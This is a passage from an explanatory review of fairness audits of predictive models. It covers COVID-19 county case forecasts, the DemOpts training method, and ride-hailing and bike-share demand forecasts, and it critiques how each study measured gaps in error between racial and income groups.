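The figure of +387.1 percent for Asian residents in phase 5 is also an extrapolation, to a county where every resident is Asian, and no such county exists. With the 0-to-1 coding, a ten-percentage-point increase in the Asian share raised the modelled error by 17 percent. If the figure applied to each percentage point instead, the same increase would have multiplied the error by about 7.5 million.

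### 1.5 million rows from 3,067 counties

The regressions treated each of the 1,526,869 rows of data as an independent observation. Each county contributed 498 rows on average, from different models, dates and lead times, and these rows are related. If a county reports a backlog of old cases in one week, every model's forecast for that week will miss. A county's racial makeup is also the same in all its rows, so more forecasts for the same counties add much less information about race than independent observations would.

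A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If each county has m rows and their errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, the standard error of a county-level coefficient should be larger by a factor of

√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The table applies this formula to the published z-values. A z-value is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its z-value is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The correlations of 0.1 and 1 are illustrative because the article does not report the actual correlation.

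| Coefficient | Published z | z if ρ = 0.1 | z if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic share | 63.8 | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| Black share | −6.9 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Asian share | −44.6 | −6.3 | −2.0 |
| Least urban | 60.3 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| Small or medium metropolitan | 26.5 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

The results for Hispanic residents and the least urban counties hold even if all the rows from a county carry the same information. The result for Black residents disappears if those rows have a correlation of only 0.1, so the audit provides no good evidence that forecasts were, on average, more accurate where more Black people lived.

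Neighbouring counties may also have similar errors, which this calculation ignores. Lopez and colleagues found that states where the ensemble did well compared with the baseline tended to be close to each other. The state controls in the county audit remove only some of this similarity.

The preprint's main tests largely avoided the problem of repeated rows by using one average loss per county. Counties were classified by their majority group or by their largest group, and both methods gave significantly higher losses in Hispanic counties than in White ones. The average difference between majority-Hispanic and majority-White counties was 0.000066 per resident, or 66 in a county of a million people, though Abrar and colleagues describe this as "hundreds" of cases. The preprint's regression on racial shares, age and COPD explained only 0.1 percent of the variation in loss, so a county's racial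 makeup is a poor predictor of whether its forecast will be good.

### Larger outbreaks, smaller counties and missed cases

Dividing the loss by population adjusts for a county's size but not for how much disease it has. Suppose two counties each have 100,000 residents. One has 100 cases and a median forecast of 80, and the other has 200 cases and a median forecast of 160. Both forecasts are 20 percent too low, but the pinball loss at the median is 10 in the first county and 20 in the second.

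A higher infection rate could therefore produce a gap even if the forecasts were equally good in percentage terms. Squaring 1.216 gives 1.48, so equal percentage errors would account for the whole coefficient if an all-Hispanic county had 48 percent more reported cases per resident than a similar all-White county. This explanation is plausible because infection rates differed between racial and ethnic groups during the pandemic. Controls for the state and the phase of the pandemic cannot rule it out, because outbreaks also differed between counties within a state.

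When Lopez and colleagues studied how forecast quality changed during an epidemic, they instead adjusted the weighted interval score for the number of reported cases, since errors naturally grow with case numbers. This score is twice the average pinball loss when both are calculated from the same seven quantiles. The same adjustment in the county audit would help separate errors caused by poor forecasting from those caused by large outbreaks.

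The unadjusted loss is still useful. If officials allocate beds according to forecasts, an error of 40 cases matters more than an error of 20, regardless of the percentage errors. An audit of possible harm could reasonably report both the adjusted and unadjusted losses.

Small populations also complicate the rural comparison. Suppose the true weekly risk is 100 cases per 100,000 people everywhere, and cases occur independently. A county of 10,000 expects 10 cases, with chance variation of about 3 cases in either direction, or 32 per 100,000. A county of one million expects 1,000 cases, with variation of about 32 cases, or 3 per 100,000. Even a perfect model would have larger errors per resident in the smaller county, so part of the rural gap may be impossible to remove.

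One way to allow for random variation is to compare each forecast with a simple baseline for the same place, which is subject to the same variation. Lopez and colleagues did this for counties divided into five groups by population. Most teams did worse relative to the baseline in smaller counties, which suggests that random variation was not the only reason for poor rural forecasts. The Hub's four-week ensemble performed about equally well relative to the baseline in counties of every size. Lopez and colleagues did not compare counties by race.

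As in District B, missed cases can hide a disparity. The forecasts were scored against the number of cases reported to a Johns Hopkins University database, and Abrar and colleagues cite evidence that Latino communities had less access to testing and that rural areas had lower testing rates. If a county records half its cases and the model learns to forecast the recorded number, both the forecast and the recorded outcome are half as large as they should be. The loss is also halved, which reduces its square root by 29 percent, a larger change than the one associated with moving from an all-White to an all-Hispanic county.

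If steady under-recording was more common in Hispanic and rural counties, the audit understated their disadvantage. Irregular reporting, such as a laboratory clearing a backlog in one week, by contrast makes the forecasts look worse. Abrar and colleagues note that their results might change if they used hospital admissions or deaths, which earlier work suggests are less biased than case counts.

The final step, drawing conclusions about people from county errors, requires more caution. For example, a model might forecast 100 cases in a county that is half Hispanic and half White, where 150 then occur. All the missed cases could be among White residents of a nursing home, but the county would still count as evidence about forecasts for Hispanic people because the regression uses only the county total. This matters less for decisions about whole counties, since a shortage of tests caused by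 a low forecast can affect everyone in the county.

### Groups left out of the audit

The audit's main analysis has no separate results for American Indian and Alaska Native people, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people, or people of more than one race. Abrar and colleagues explain that most counties have too few residents from these groups for the regression to detect a pattern. The table shows the distribution across the 3,067 counties.

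| Group | Median share | Mean share | Counties above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.70% | 1.53% | 1,036 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.40% | 2.00% | 643 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.12% | 0.24% | 71 |

The explanation is convincing for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people, who make up more than 1 percent of the population in only 71 counties. It is weaker for American Indian and Alaska Native people. Their mean share is higher than the Asian share but their median is lower, so they are concentrated in fewer counties. A regression needs variation between counties, and a group that is numerous in some counties and almost absent in most can provide it. The auditors kept Asian residents in the analysis partly because they are an important group in metropolitan areas, where COVID-19 had especially pronounced effects.

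The omission also affects the other results, because the regression includes groups without their own variables in the comparison population along with White residents. A county with many Native residents and few Black, Hispanic or Asian ones therefore affects the baseline for the other groups.

Forecasts for Native communities warranted particular scrutiny. According to CDC figures cited by Abrar and colleagues, misclassification of race on death certificates led to a 33 percent undercount of COVID-19 deaths among non-Hispanic American Indian and Alaska Native people. The undercount was 3 percent for both Hispanic people and non-Hispanic Asian and Pacific Islander people. These figures do not directly measure missing cases, but they show how poor the records for a small group can be.

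An auditor could list the counties where Native residents are a large share of the population and report the forecast errors there directly, with wide margins of uncertainty. This would reveal a severe local failure that a regression that leaves out the group cannot detect, though it would not support a precise national estimate.

### Publishing fairness with the forecast

Abrar and colleagues argue that errors could lead to unfair decisions because the CDC used the forecasts in official communications, but the audit does not trace any forecast to a decision about beds, tests or restrictions. Lopez and colleagues confirm that the government included case forecasts in its web pages and situation updates, and cite a suggestion that people could use the forecasts to judge their own risk. It is not known how often anyone acted on a county forecast.

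To inform such users, Abrar and colleagues built a public dashboard with a "fairness nutritional card" for each model, an idea borrowed from food labels. The card gives the model's name, the average difference in loss between two groups of counties, the number of counties and predictions, and a ratio:

accuracy equality ratio = loss in the group's counties / loss in the reference counties

For race, the dashboard assigns each county to its largest racial or ethnic group. A ratio of 1 means equal losses, and a ratio of 1.5 means the loss in the group's counties is 50 percent higher. These ratios use the loss itself, so they are easier to interpret than the regression coefficients.

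The article compares two models' cards for Hispanic counties. IowaStateLW-STEM had a median ratio of 1.588, with values from 1.172 to 4.772 across phases and lead times. LUcompUncertLab-VAR_3streams had a median ratio of 1.280, with values from 1.228 to 1.334. Abrar and colleagues suggest that the second model might be a better choice because its highest ratio was lower.

The cards do not quite justify that choice. One covers 80,704 predictions and the other 53,284, and teams submitted forecasts over different periods. Since the gaps changed so much between phases, a model's ratio depends partly on when its team was active. A fair comparison would use only the counties, weeks and lead times that both models covered. The Asian ratio has a further weakness because Asian residents were the largest group in only six counties, according to Abrar and colleagues' preprint.

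A low ratio can also come from a model that is equally inaccurate for every group, so users need each group's loss and mean signed error next to the ratio. Some of the same researchers also developed DemOpts, a method for reducing gaps in error between groups during model training.

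## Correcting COVID-19 forecasts during development

Abrar and colleagues audited the Hub's forecasts after the CDC had stopped posting them. Developers can look for disparities earlier, while they can still change the model. Researchers at Google and Harvard checked their COVID-19 Public Forecasts and reported no major concerns, although percentage errors were nearly three times as large in the most sparsely populated counties as in the densest. A University of Maryland team tried to reduce disparities with DemOpts, a training method that penalises links between a network's errors and the racial makeup of counties. DemOpts narrowed some gaps in relative terms, but its forecasts were worse for every group.

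### Where unfairness can enter a forecast

Google Cloud and the Harvard Global Health Institute launched their forecasts for US states and counties in August 2020. They published a fairness analysis at the same time and urged users to read it (Sava, 2020, *Google Cloud AI and Harvard Global Health Institute Collaborate on new COVID-19*). The compartmental model uses machine learning to estimate how fast people move between compartments, for example from infected to hospitalised.

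Tsai, Arik and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in pandemic forecasting*, use the project to explain where developers can introduce unfairness, starting with the choice of what to forecast. Case forecasts for Black and Hispanic communities may be too low because these communities had less access to tests than White ones. Officials may then send them fewer resources, leaving testing even further behind. Hospital data have gaps too, because smaller and poorer hospitals find it harder to report. The team still forecast cases and hospital admissions because planners needed those forecasts, but during training it gave errors in deaths more weight than errors in cases (Arık, Shor and colleagues, 2021, *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology*).

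Inputs such as race can also cause problems. Race may improve a forecast because it is correlated with things like household size and type of work, but a model that relies on it may fail when those circumstances change. Tsai and colleagues advise developers to train a model with and without each such variable, and to look for research that explains any large effect. They kept age and population density in their own model but left out race and gender, which they used only to group the results.

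The size of the forecast area matters because large totals can hide local outbreaks. In June 2020, falling cases in New York pulled down the national total while cases grew exponentially in Florida and Arizona. County forecasts reveal such differences, but county data are noisier, and people cross county borders more often than state borders. Compartmental models usually assume that everyone in a compartment behaves alike, although people who must work on site are more exposed than people who can work from home. An error in one compartment spreads to the others because the model calculates them together.

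### Errors by race, income and population density

According to Tsai and colleagues, a model should be about equally accurate for different groups. To check this, they sorted US counties by a characteristic, such as the share of Black residents, and split them into four groups with equal numbers of counties. They then compared the groups' mean absolute percentage error (the size of each forecast's error divided by the actual outcome, averaged over the forecasts). The supplement to a preprint evaluating the model, *A prospective evaluation of AI-enabled epidemiology to forecast COVID-19 in the USA*, gives the results for 28-day forecasts of deaths from November 2020 to January 2021.

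| Counties sorted by | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black share | 29.4% | 23.7% | 19.2% | 8.3% |
| Hispanic share | 24.1% | 18.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| White share | 10.2% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Median income | 18.1% | 21.5% | 19.0% | 21.6% |
| Population density | 32.4% | 21.7% | 14.8% | 11.9% |

By this measure, forecasts were most accurate in the counties with the highest share of Black residents, so the table gives no sign of a disadvantage for Black communities. But it also doesn't show the similar accuracy across groups that the team had set as its standard.

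Small death counts probably explain much of the pattern. In a county with five deaths, an error of one death is a 20 percent error. Of all the characteristics tested, the number of deaths had the strongest rank correlation with the percentage error, at −0.48. When the researchers held the other demographic characteristics constant, the correlation with the Black share of the population weakened from −0.31 to −0.01. The correlation with population density weakened from −0.31 to −0.15 but remained statistically significant. Arık and colleagues nevertheless list density as unrelated to the errors.

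These controls make a racial gap hard to detect. In most counties the White, Black and Hispanic shares add up to nearly 100 percent, so holding two of them constant leaves little variation in the third. Controls also only help to explain a gap, and people in a remote county get a less accurate forecast whatever the cause.

### When absolute and relative errors disagree

The results also depend on expressing errors as percentages. Absolute errors tend to grow with the size of an outbreak, as they did in the Hub audit, so Tsai and colleagues divided the errors by deaths. They considered deaths the outcome least likely to be undercounted in poorer places. Many Native deaths were hidden because death certificates misrecorded race, but this does not affect the check, which uses each county's total deaths.

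In an invented example, two counties each have 100,000 residents.

| County | Actual deaths | Forecast | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder hit | 200 | 170 | 30 | 15% |
| Less affected | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The forecast for the harder-hit county is worse by absolute error, while the forecast for the less affected county is worse by relative error. As with the Hub's forecasts, absolute error is the better guide to harm when officials allocate beds or staff. Relative error is more useful for judging how well the model works in each place.

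An error of 8.3 percent in a county with 400 deaths is 33 deaths, while an error of 29.4 percent in a county with 20 deaths is six. An auditor who reports only percentages can therefore overlook forecasts that fall short by many deaths in the places where many people die, and Black, Hispanic and Indigenous communities were among the hardest hit.

The measured error also depends on which deaths the auditor divides by. Tsai and colleagues used all deaths since the start of the pandemic. Suppose two counties each have 20 deaths in the next four weeks, and the model forecasts 10 in each. If one county had 180 earlier deaths and the other had 20, the errors are 5 percent and 25 percent of the cumulative totals, although the model missed half of the new deaths in both. For US states, Arık and colleagues report average errors of 5.4 percent for cumulative deaths and 24.2 percent for new deaths.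 The county comparison may therefore understate how badly the model forecast new deaths in counties that had many deaths early on.

*Google Cloud, Harvard Global Health Institute release improved COVID-19 Public Forecasts* (Pfister, 2020) reports that the team's 2020 analysis covered both absolute and relative errors. VentureBeat's *Google and Harvard release COVID-19 prediction models* quotes the analysis's finding that both were lower than a comparison model's in mainly African American, mainly Hispanic and mainly white counties. This result is favorable for each group, but a model can outperform another for every group and still be much less accurate for one group than for another.

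### How DemOpts changes training

When a check finds a disparity, Tsai and colleagues recommend changing the data or the training, and telling users about any problem that remains. They expect that fairness methods in training will generally slightly reduce accuracy and make the model much fairer. Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization*.

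Their method, DemOpts, modifies the training of a temporal fusion transformer, a type of neural network for time series. The network used past cases, SafeGraph data on travel into each county, and the county's racial and ethnic makeup to forecast daily cases up to 50 days ahead. The data covered March to November 2020, with 207 days for training and 49 for testing.

Normally, such a network learns by adjusting itself to reduce its pinball loss, L. DemOpts first calculates this loss for a set of forecasts and then fits a regression:

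L = α + β₁D₁ + β₂D₂ + β₃D₃ + β₄D₄ + β₅ × lead time

Here D₁ to D₄ are the shares of four racial and ethnic groups in the county. If a group's coefficient is statistically significant (p below 0.005), DemOpts increases the loss:

adjusted L = L × (1 + Σ|βⱼ|Dⱼ)

The sum covers only the significant groups. Suppose two counties each have a loss of 10, and the only significant coefficient is 0.5, for the Hispanic share. In the county that is 60 percent Hispanic, the adjusted loss is 10 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 13. In the county that is 10 percent Hispanic, it is 10.5. Training then adjusts the network to reduce these larger losses.

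Because the formula uses the absolute value of β, a coefficient of −0.5 has the same effect as one of 0.5. If forecasts are already better where more Black people live, DemOpts still puts extra weight on errors in those counties, which by itself would make their forecasts even better. To close the gap, training must bring β closer to zero, either by reducing the larger errors or by increasing the smaller ones. Only the ordinary loss discourages increasing the smaller errors.

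Awasthi and colleagues compared DemOpts with the unmodified network and three existing methods. Two of the existing methods, the individual and group fairness penalties, increase the loss according to how much the model overestimates for different groups. In their original forms, the individual penalty compares similar cases from different groups pair by pair, while the group penalty averages the differences first, so the differences can cancel out. The third method, sufficiency, trains a shared network together with a separate network for each group to try to make the loss independent of group membership.

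### Closer ratios, larger errors

For the test, the researchers labelled each county by its largest racial or ethnic group. The table shows the average pinball loss per 1,000 residents.

| Label (number of counties) | Unmodified | Individual | Group | Sufficiency | DemOpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian (6) | 0.482 | 0.444 | 0.472 | 0.479 | 1.741 |
| Black (127) | 0.600 | 0.570 | 0.674 | 0.598 | 1.015 |
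| Hispanic (126) | 2.784 | 2.951 | 3.131 | 2.776 | 3.597 |
| White (2,825) | 2.546 | 2.961 | 2.987 | 2.540 | 3.192 |

The unmodified network was far more accurate in Asian and Black counties than in White ones. DemOpts raised the ratio of Asian to White losses from 0.19 to 0.55 and the ratio of Black to White losses from 0.24 to 0.32, where 1 means parity. The Hispanic ratio moved slightly away from parity, from 1.09 to 1.13.

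These ratios changed because losses rose by 25 percent in White counties, 29 percent in Hispanic counties, 69 percent in Black counties and 261 percent in Asian counties. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that DemOpts scores better on fairness because it considerably increases errors in Asian and Black counties, and they call this a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. But forecasts did not improve for any group. If an auditor set a maximum error for every group, as *Fair Regression* proposes, DemOpts would fail whenever the unmodified network failed.

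The gap in errors between Black and White counties narrowed as a ratio but grew in absolute terms, from 1.95 to 2.18 per 1,000 residents. Whether DemOpts made errors more equal therefore depends on the measure.

The individual penalty almost equalised losses in Hispanic and White counties, but it raised both. Only the sufficiency method reduced the loss for every group. The reductions were under 1 percent, and the ratios hardly changed.

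Awasthi and colleagues also report that DemOpts eliminated the statistically significant differences between Asian counties and both White and Hispanic ones. With only six Asian counties, the test can easily miss a real difference. The differences reported for DemOpts also do not match the averages above. Hispanic losses are about 0.2 lower than White losses in the test results but 0.4 higher in the averages. Awasthi and colleagues write that DemOpts came 69.4 percent closer to parity than the next-best method for Asian counties and 23 percent closer for Black ones, but the distances they report imply 44 and 11 percent.

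### What county labels hide

The Google team also used counties to represent groups. Google Cloud's *COVID-19 Public Forecasts*, a case study of the project, lists the assumption that counties with many members of a group are "good proxies" for the whole group. Labelling a county by its largest group loses even more information. A county that is 45 percent White, 40 percent Black and 15 percent Hispanic gets the same label as one that is 98 percent White, and its errors count only towards the White average. Almost 92 percent of the counties in the DemOpts test had the White label, so the results for Black and Hispanic counties leave out everyone in those groups who lives elsewhere. No county had a Native American label. A county of 5,000 people also counts as much in its group's average as one of five million.

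DemOpts uses population shares instead of the labels in training. Awasthi and colleagues also tested how strongly errors were linked to population shares, and found the link weakest with DemOpts. This test is better for mixed counties, but a method can still pass it by making good forecasts worse. Neither approach can show whose cases the model missed within a county.

### Equal errors against incomplete counts

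DemOpts equalises errors measured against reported cases, so missing cases can distort its results, as they did in the District B audit. For example, two counties of equal size could each have 100 true cases, but the second might report only 50.

| Testing | True cases | Recorded cases | Forecast | Error against records | Error against truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
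| Poor | 100 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 60 |

Training could equalise the measured errors by raising the error in the county with poor testing from 10 to 20. If the forecast fell to 30, the true shortfall would grow to 70. If it rose to 70, the true shortfall would shrink to 30. Either forecast would have a measured error of 20, so equalising the errors could help or harm the county.

This could matter for the DemOpts results, because Black communities had less access to testing and Black counties had low measured errors. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the case or mobility data may be more biased for Asian and Black groups, but they did not test this.

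Another approach is to correct the case counts before training. Smolyak, Abrar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Case Correction Methods on the Fairness of COVID-19*, tried two ways of doing so with simple linear forecasting models. One estimates cases from later deaths:

estimated cases = deaths / (age factor × benchmark fatality rate)

The benchmark is the share of known cases that ended in death in a country with widespread testing, such as South Korea. The age factor adjusts for the age of a county's population. With a fatality rate of 1 percent and an age factor of 1.25, 10 deaths imply 800 cases. This method widened the gap in forecast error between majority-White and majority-minority counties, possibly because it adjusts for age but not for access to care. If patients of the same age die more often in one county, the method will overestimate cases there.

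The other method, which estimates the trend in infections from both cases and deaths, narrowed the gap or left it about the same. However, Smolyak and colleagues scored the models trained on corrected counts against corrected counts, so a narrower gap does not show that the forecasts were closer to the true number of infections. Blood surveys can provide an independent check, but they are too slow to keep up with a changing outbreak. One that Smolyak and colleagues cite found 3 to 10 times as many infections as official counts in various periods of 2020.

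## Ride-hailing and bike-share demand in poorer neighbourhoods

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft forecast how many trips will start in each part of a city over the next few minutes or hours, and steer empty cars towards where they expect customers. Bike-share operators use similar forecasts to decide where to move bikes and build stations. If a forecast is too low for a poor neighbourhood, fewer vehicles go there, so an auditor needs the sign of the error as well as its size. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction*, found that neural networks forecast too few trips in Chicago's Black neighbourhoods. However, they measured the error against completed trips, which are also fewer where service is scarce.

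### Recorded trips and real demand

*Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* (2025) distinguishes observed demand, the number of successful pick-ups in an operator's records, from real demand, which also includes people who wanted a vehicle but couldn't get one. In an invented example, ten people an hour look for a scooter in each of two areas, but scooters are available 90 percent of the time in area A and 40 percent in area B.

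| Area | People looking | Trips recorded | Forecast | Signed error against trips | Signed error against demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 5 | +1 | −5 |

The forecast for B is slightly higher than the number of recorded trips, but only half what it should be given the number of people looking for a scooter. The records are incomplete, as they were in District B, but here the gap is caused by where the operator places its scooters. If the operator follows the forecast, it creates a feedback loop in which B stays short of scooters and so keeps producing few trips.

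People also walk to find a vehicle. As Paul, Flynn and Overney (2023) point out in *Estimating Censored Spatial-Temporal Demand with Applications to Shared Micromobility*, the records then show demand where the vehicle was, not where the person started. Some of the demand recorded in a well-served area can therefore come from neighbouring areas.

### Under-prediction in Chicago

Zheng and colleagues used Chicago's public records of ride-hailing trips taken between 6 am and 10 pm from November 2018 to December 2019. They divided the study area into 175 one-kilometre squares and forecast the number of trips starting in each square in the next hour. The inputs included trips in the previous six hours, rainfall and the type of day. They tested the forecasts on the last 124 days.

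A square counted as a Black community if more than half its residents were Black, which gave 73 Black and 102 non-Black communities. It counted as low-income if more than 25 percent of its residents had a household income below $25,000. The paper reports 90 low-income communities, but its average errors are consistent only with about 129, so the results by race are more dependable than those by income.

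The table shows the average absolute error in trips per square per hour. ARIMA is a classical statistical method that extrapolates from each square's past trips. Conv-LSTM is an existing neural network that also learns from neighbouring squares. SA-Net is the network Zheng and colleagues developed.

| Model | All squares | Black communities | Non-Black communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 7.16 | 1.36 | 11.31 |
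| Conv-LSTM | 6.36 | 1.81 | 9.61 |
| SA-Net | 6.28 | 1.69 | 9.56 |

Errors were smaller in Black communities because far fewer trips started there. Replacing ARIMA with Conv-LSTM cut the overall error by 11 percent but raised the error in Black communities by a third.

On average, Conv-LSTM's forecasts were 35 percent too low in Black communities and 1 percent too high elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues interpret such a shortfall as the chance that someone who wants a ride can't get one if the company supplies exactly as many cars as it forecasts.

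The researchers attribute the under-prediction to training models to reduce percentage errors, as they partly did. Suppose a square has one trip in half of all hours and four in the other half, an average of 2.5. The constant forecast with the smallest average squared percentage error is 1.18, because over-predicting in an hour with one trip gives a large percentage error. This lowers forecasts most in places with few trips.

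The measure of under-prediction also distorts the results for quiet areas, because it skips hours without trips. If a square averages one trip every two hours, a forecast of 0.5 trips an hour is right on average but at least 50 percent too low in every hour the measure includes. In busier squares, the measure can make forecasts look too high. If a square averages five trips an hour and trips occur independently, a correct forecast will appear about 29 percent too high, because unusually quiet hours produce the largest percentage errors. The 35 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many cars would be missing. Comparing each group's total forecast with its total trips would avoid both problems.

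### How SA-Net narrowed the gap

Conv-LSTM forecasts each square partly from the squares around it, using the same weights throughout the city. SA-Net multiplies each neighbour's weight by a measure of social similarity:

K = exp[−½(f₁ − f₂)²]

f₁ and f₂ are scores that the network calculates for the two squares from 13 characteristics, including income, race, age and car ownership. A neighbouring square keeps its full weight if its score is the same, and 14 percent of it if the scores differ by 2. For a poor residential square next to a business district, the network can then learn mostly from similar squares. Adding the same characteristics to Conv-LSTM as extra inputs instead made its forecasts slightly worse.

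Zheng and colleagues also added a fairness penalty to the training of both networks. One version of the penalty grows when percentage errors rise or fall with the share of Black residents, and another uses the share of low-income residents. The table shows the results without the penalty and with its strongest setting. Negative percentages mean the forecasts were too low.

| Model | Penalty | Average error, all squares | Black communities | Non-Black communities |
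|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-LSTM | None | 6.36 | −35.0% | +1.1% |
| Conv-LSTM | Race | 6.37 | −5.2% | +3.2% |
| Conv-LSTM | Income | 6.30 | +3.0% | +3.2% |
| SA-Net | None | 6.28 | −23.5% | +3.7% |
| SA-Net | Race | 6.23 | −12.4% | −1.2% |
| SA-Net | Income | 6.26 | −18.2% | +2.5% |

The penalty improved fairness more than the new network did. Conv-LSTM with the race penalty had a smaller racial gap than SA-Net with the same penalty, and the income penalty almost eliminated Conv-LSTM's racial gap. Unlike DemOpts, these corrections barely reduced overall accuracy. Zheng and colleagues report absolute errors by group only for networks trained without the penalty, so it is unclear whether any version matched ARIMA's accuracy in Black communities.

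Averages over the whole day can also hide errors that cancel out. With the race penalty, Conv-LSTM's forecasts for Black communities were about right in the morning peak but too high after 6 pm.

### Later forecasts and waiting times

Zhuang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, again studied Chicago, using data from late 2019 and four existing networks. One, STGCN, forecast too few trips in the south of the city and too many in the centre. They tried to correct such patterns without giving the networks demographic data by discouraging errors in the same direction in neighbouring areas. Because Chicago is so segregated, breaking up these clusters of similar errors also weakened the link between errors and race.

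Across 12 experiments, an index of that link fell by 47 percent on average, while the average absolute error rose by 7 percent. One version of the AGCRN network almost eliminated the link while raising the error by less than 1 percent, but the STGCN version that reduced the link most raised the error by 34 percent. The method would probably help less in a city where racial groups live closer together.

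Which areas get poor forecasts can also change over time. *FairTP* (2024), a study of traffic forecasts, describes regions as alternating between "sacrifice" and "benefit" as the accuracy of their forecasts falls and rises.

*Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of forecasts on service. The researchers trained networks on Manhattan trips from 2019, some with an extra penalty for over-prediction, then used the forecasts to direct 2,000 simulated cars between 63 zones for one day. The table includes the version they considered the best balance of efficiency and fairness, which also had a penalty for uneven errors.

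| Forecast used to direct cars | Average wait | Standard deviation of waits between zones |
|---|---|---|
| Actual trips, known in advance | 89.65 s | 22.07 s |
| Standard network | 89.83 s | 22.52 s |
| Network with both penalties | 89.39 s | 21.06 s |

The network with both penalties slightly under-predicted demand on average, but dispatching cars by its forecasts led to shorter and more even waits than dispatching them with perfect knowledge of the day's trips. Guo and colleagues explain that cautious forecasts avoid sending cars on needless journeys, and that the dispatching method is only approximate. Making the forecasts more cautious improved the service only up to a point.

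Under-prediction is therefore not always harmful. When the number of cars is fixed, a forecast that is equally low everywhere leaves each zone with about the same share of them, whereas one that is low only in the south of Chicago shifts cars north. But the differences in average wait in Manhattan were under half a second and came from a single simulated day. Guo and colleagues also compared waits between zones, not between racial or income groups.

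### Bike stations with no history

When a bike-share system expands, the operator has to forecast demand at stations that have no past trips. Existing networks are often uneven. *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* (Zhao and Luo, 2026) reports that in Manhattan, the richest fifth of neighbourhoods has 22.8 stations per 10,000 residents and the poorest fifth has 6.3. A model trained on such a network may underestimate demand in poorer neighbourhoods because people there make fewer trips when they have few stations to use.

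Zhao and Luo's model, FairGIN, forecasts trips at a new station from its surroundings, such as shops, roads and taxi traffic, and from existing stations that resemble it. The researchers trained it by repeatedly hiding the trip history of 15 percent of existing stations and having it forecast their trips as if they were new. They tested it on 312 new stations in New York and 61 in Seattle. They classed stations as richer or poorer according to whether the median income of the surrounding census tract was above or below the city's median.

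To measure fairness, they used two gaps that Yan and Howe (2020) had proposed in *Fairness-Aware Demand Prediction for New Mobility*. The region-based fairness gap gives each area a single label:

region-based gap = forecast trips per resident in richer areas − forecast trips per resident in poorer areas

The individual-based fairness gap allows for areas with a mixture of residents. In the form given by Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *FairDRL-ST*, it is

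individual-based gap = Σŷw⁺ / Σpw⁺ − Σŷw⁻ / Σpw⁻

For each area, ŷ is the forecast number of trips, p is the population, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the shares of richer and poorer residents. In an invented example, two areas have 1,000 residents each. In the first, 80 percent of residents are in the richer group and the forecast is 300 trips, while in the second, 40 percent are in the richer group and the forecast is 100. The region-based gap is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 trips per resident. The individual-based gap is smaller, at 280/1,200 − 120/800, or about 0.08, because each group has members in both areas. Zhao and Luo use a variant that averages the stations' rates per resident instead of pooling their trips.

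Both gaps compare forecasts, not errors, so they work like selection rates. A forecast of zero trips everywhere would have no gap, so it would usually score better than one that matched the records exactly. In the New York taxi records that Zhao, Shao and colleagues used, the region-based gap was 114.8, with populations measured as shares of the city's total. Yan and Howe's model, FairST, had a region-based gap of 10.6 when trained with a penalty on the individual-based gap, so its forecasts were much more equal than the recorded trips. That is desirable if poor service caused the difference in trips, but the gap cannot show whether it did.

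Zhao and Luo compared FairGIN with nine other methods. Of those nine, the table includes ARIMA, KITS (the most accurate) and FairST (the one with the smallest gaps). Errors are average absolute errors in hourly trips.

| Method | New York: error | Region gap | Individual gap | Seattle: error | Region gap | Individual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.67 | 2.47 | 2.04 | 3.89 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
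| KITS | 2.65 | 2.02 | 1.68 | 2.19 | 1.71 | 1.44 |
| FairST | 3.73 | 1.71 | 1.42 | 3.06 | 1.38 | 1.16 |
| FairGIN | 2.23 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

FairGIN had the smallest errors and the smallest gaps in both cities. It is unclear whether its fairness penalty raised or lowered the error, because the paper reports in one place that removing the penalty made the error 2.2 percent larger and in another that adding it did.

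The gaps were smaller, but accuracy was still unequal. In a separate test on 16 new stations in the New York data, the average error was 1.113 at the ten poorer stations and 0.343 at the six richer ones. Half of the poorer stations were in census tracts without income data, and these had the largest errors. The sample is small, and Zhao and Luo do not report whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

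The researchers also simulated choosing which stations to build. Poorer areas contained 52 percent of the candidate stations in New York but only 20 percent of the ten with the highest forecasts. Adding a bonus of 0.2 to the score of every station in a poorer area raised those areas' share of the top ten to 60 percent. If both rankings used FairGIN's forecasts, as the paper describes, the fairness penalty was not enough to get many stations chosen in poorer areas without the bonus.

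The poorer stations chosen with the bonus had a higher average forecast than those chosen without it, which casts doubt on this simulation. This would be impossible if both rankings used the same forecasts, because giving every poorer station an equal bonus can only add poorer stations with lower forecasts to those already chosen.

### Estimating unmet demand

The Chicago, Manhattan and bike-share studies all treated recorded trips as actual demand. Paul and colleagues instead estimated how many people had wanted a scooter in Providence, Rhode Island, in the summer of 2019. The city required each operator to have at least 5 percent of its trips in each of five regions, and operators often fell short. Officials wanted to know whether the cause was too few scooters or too little demand.

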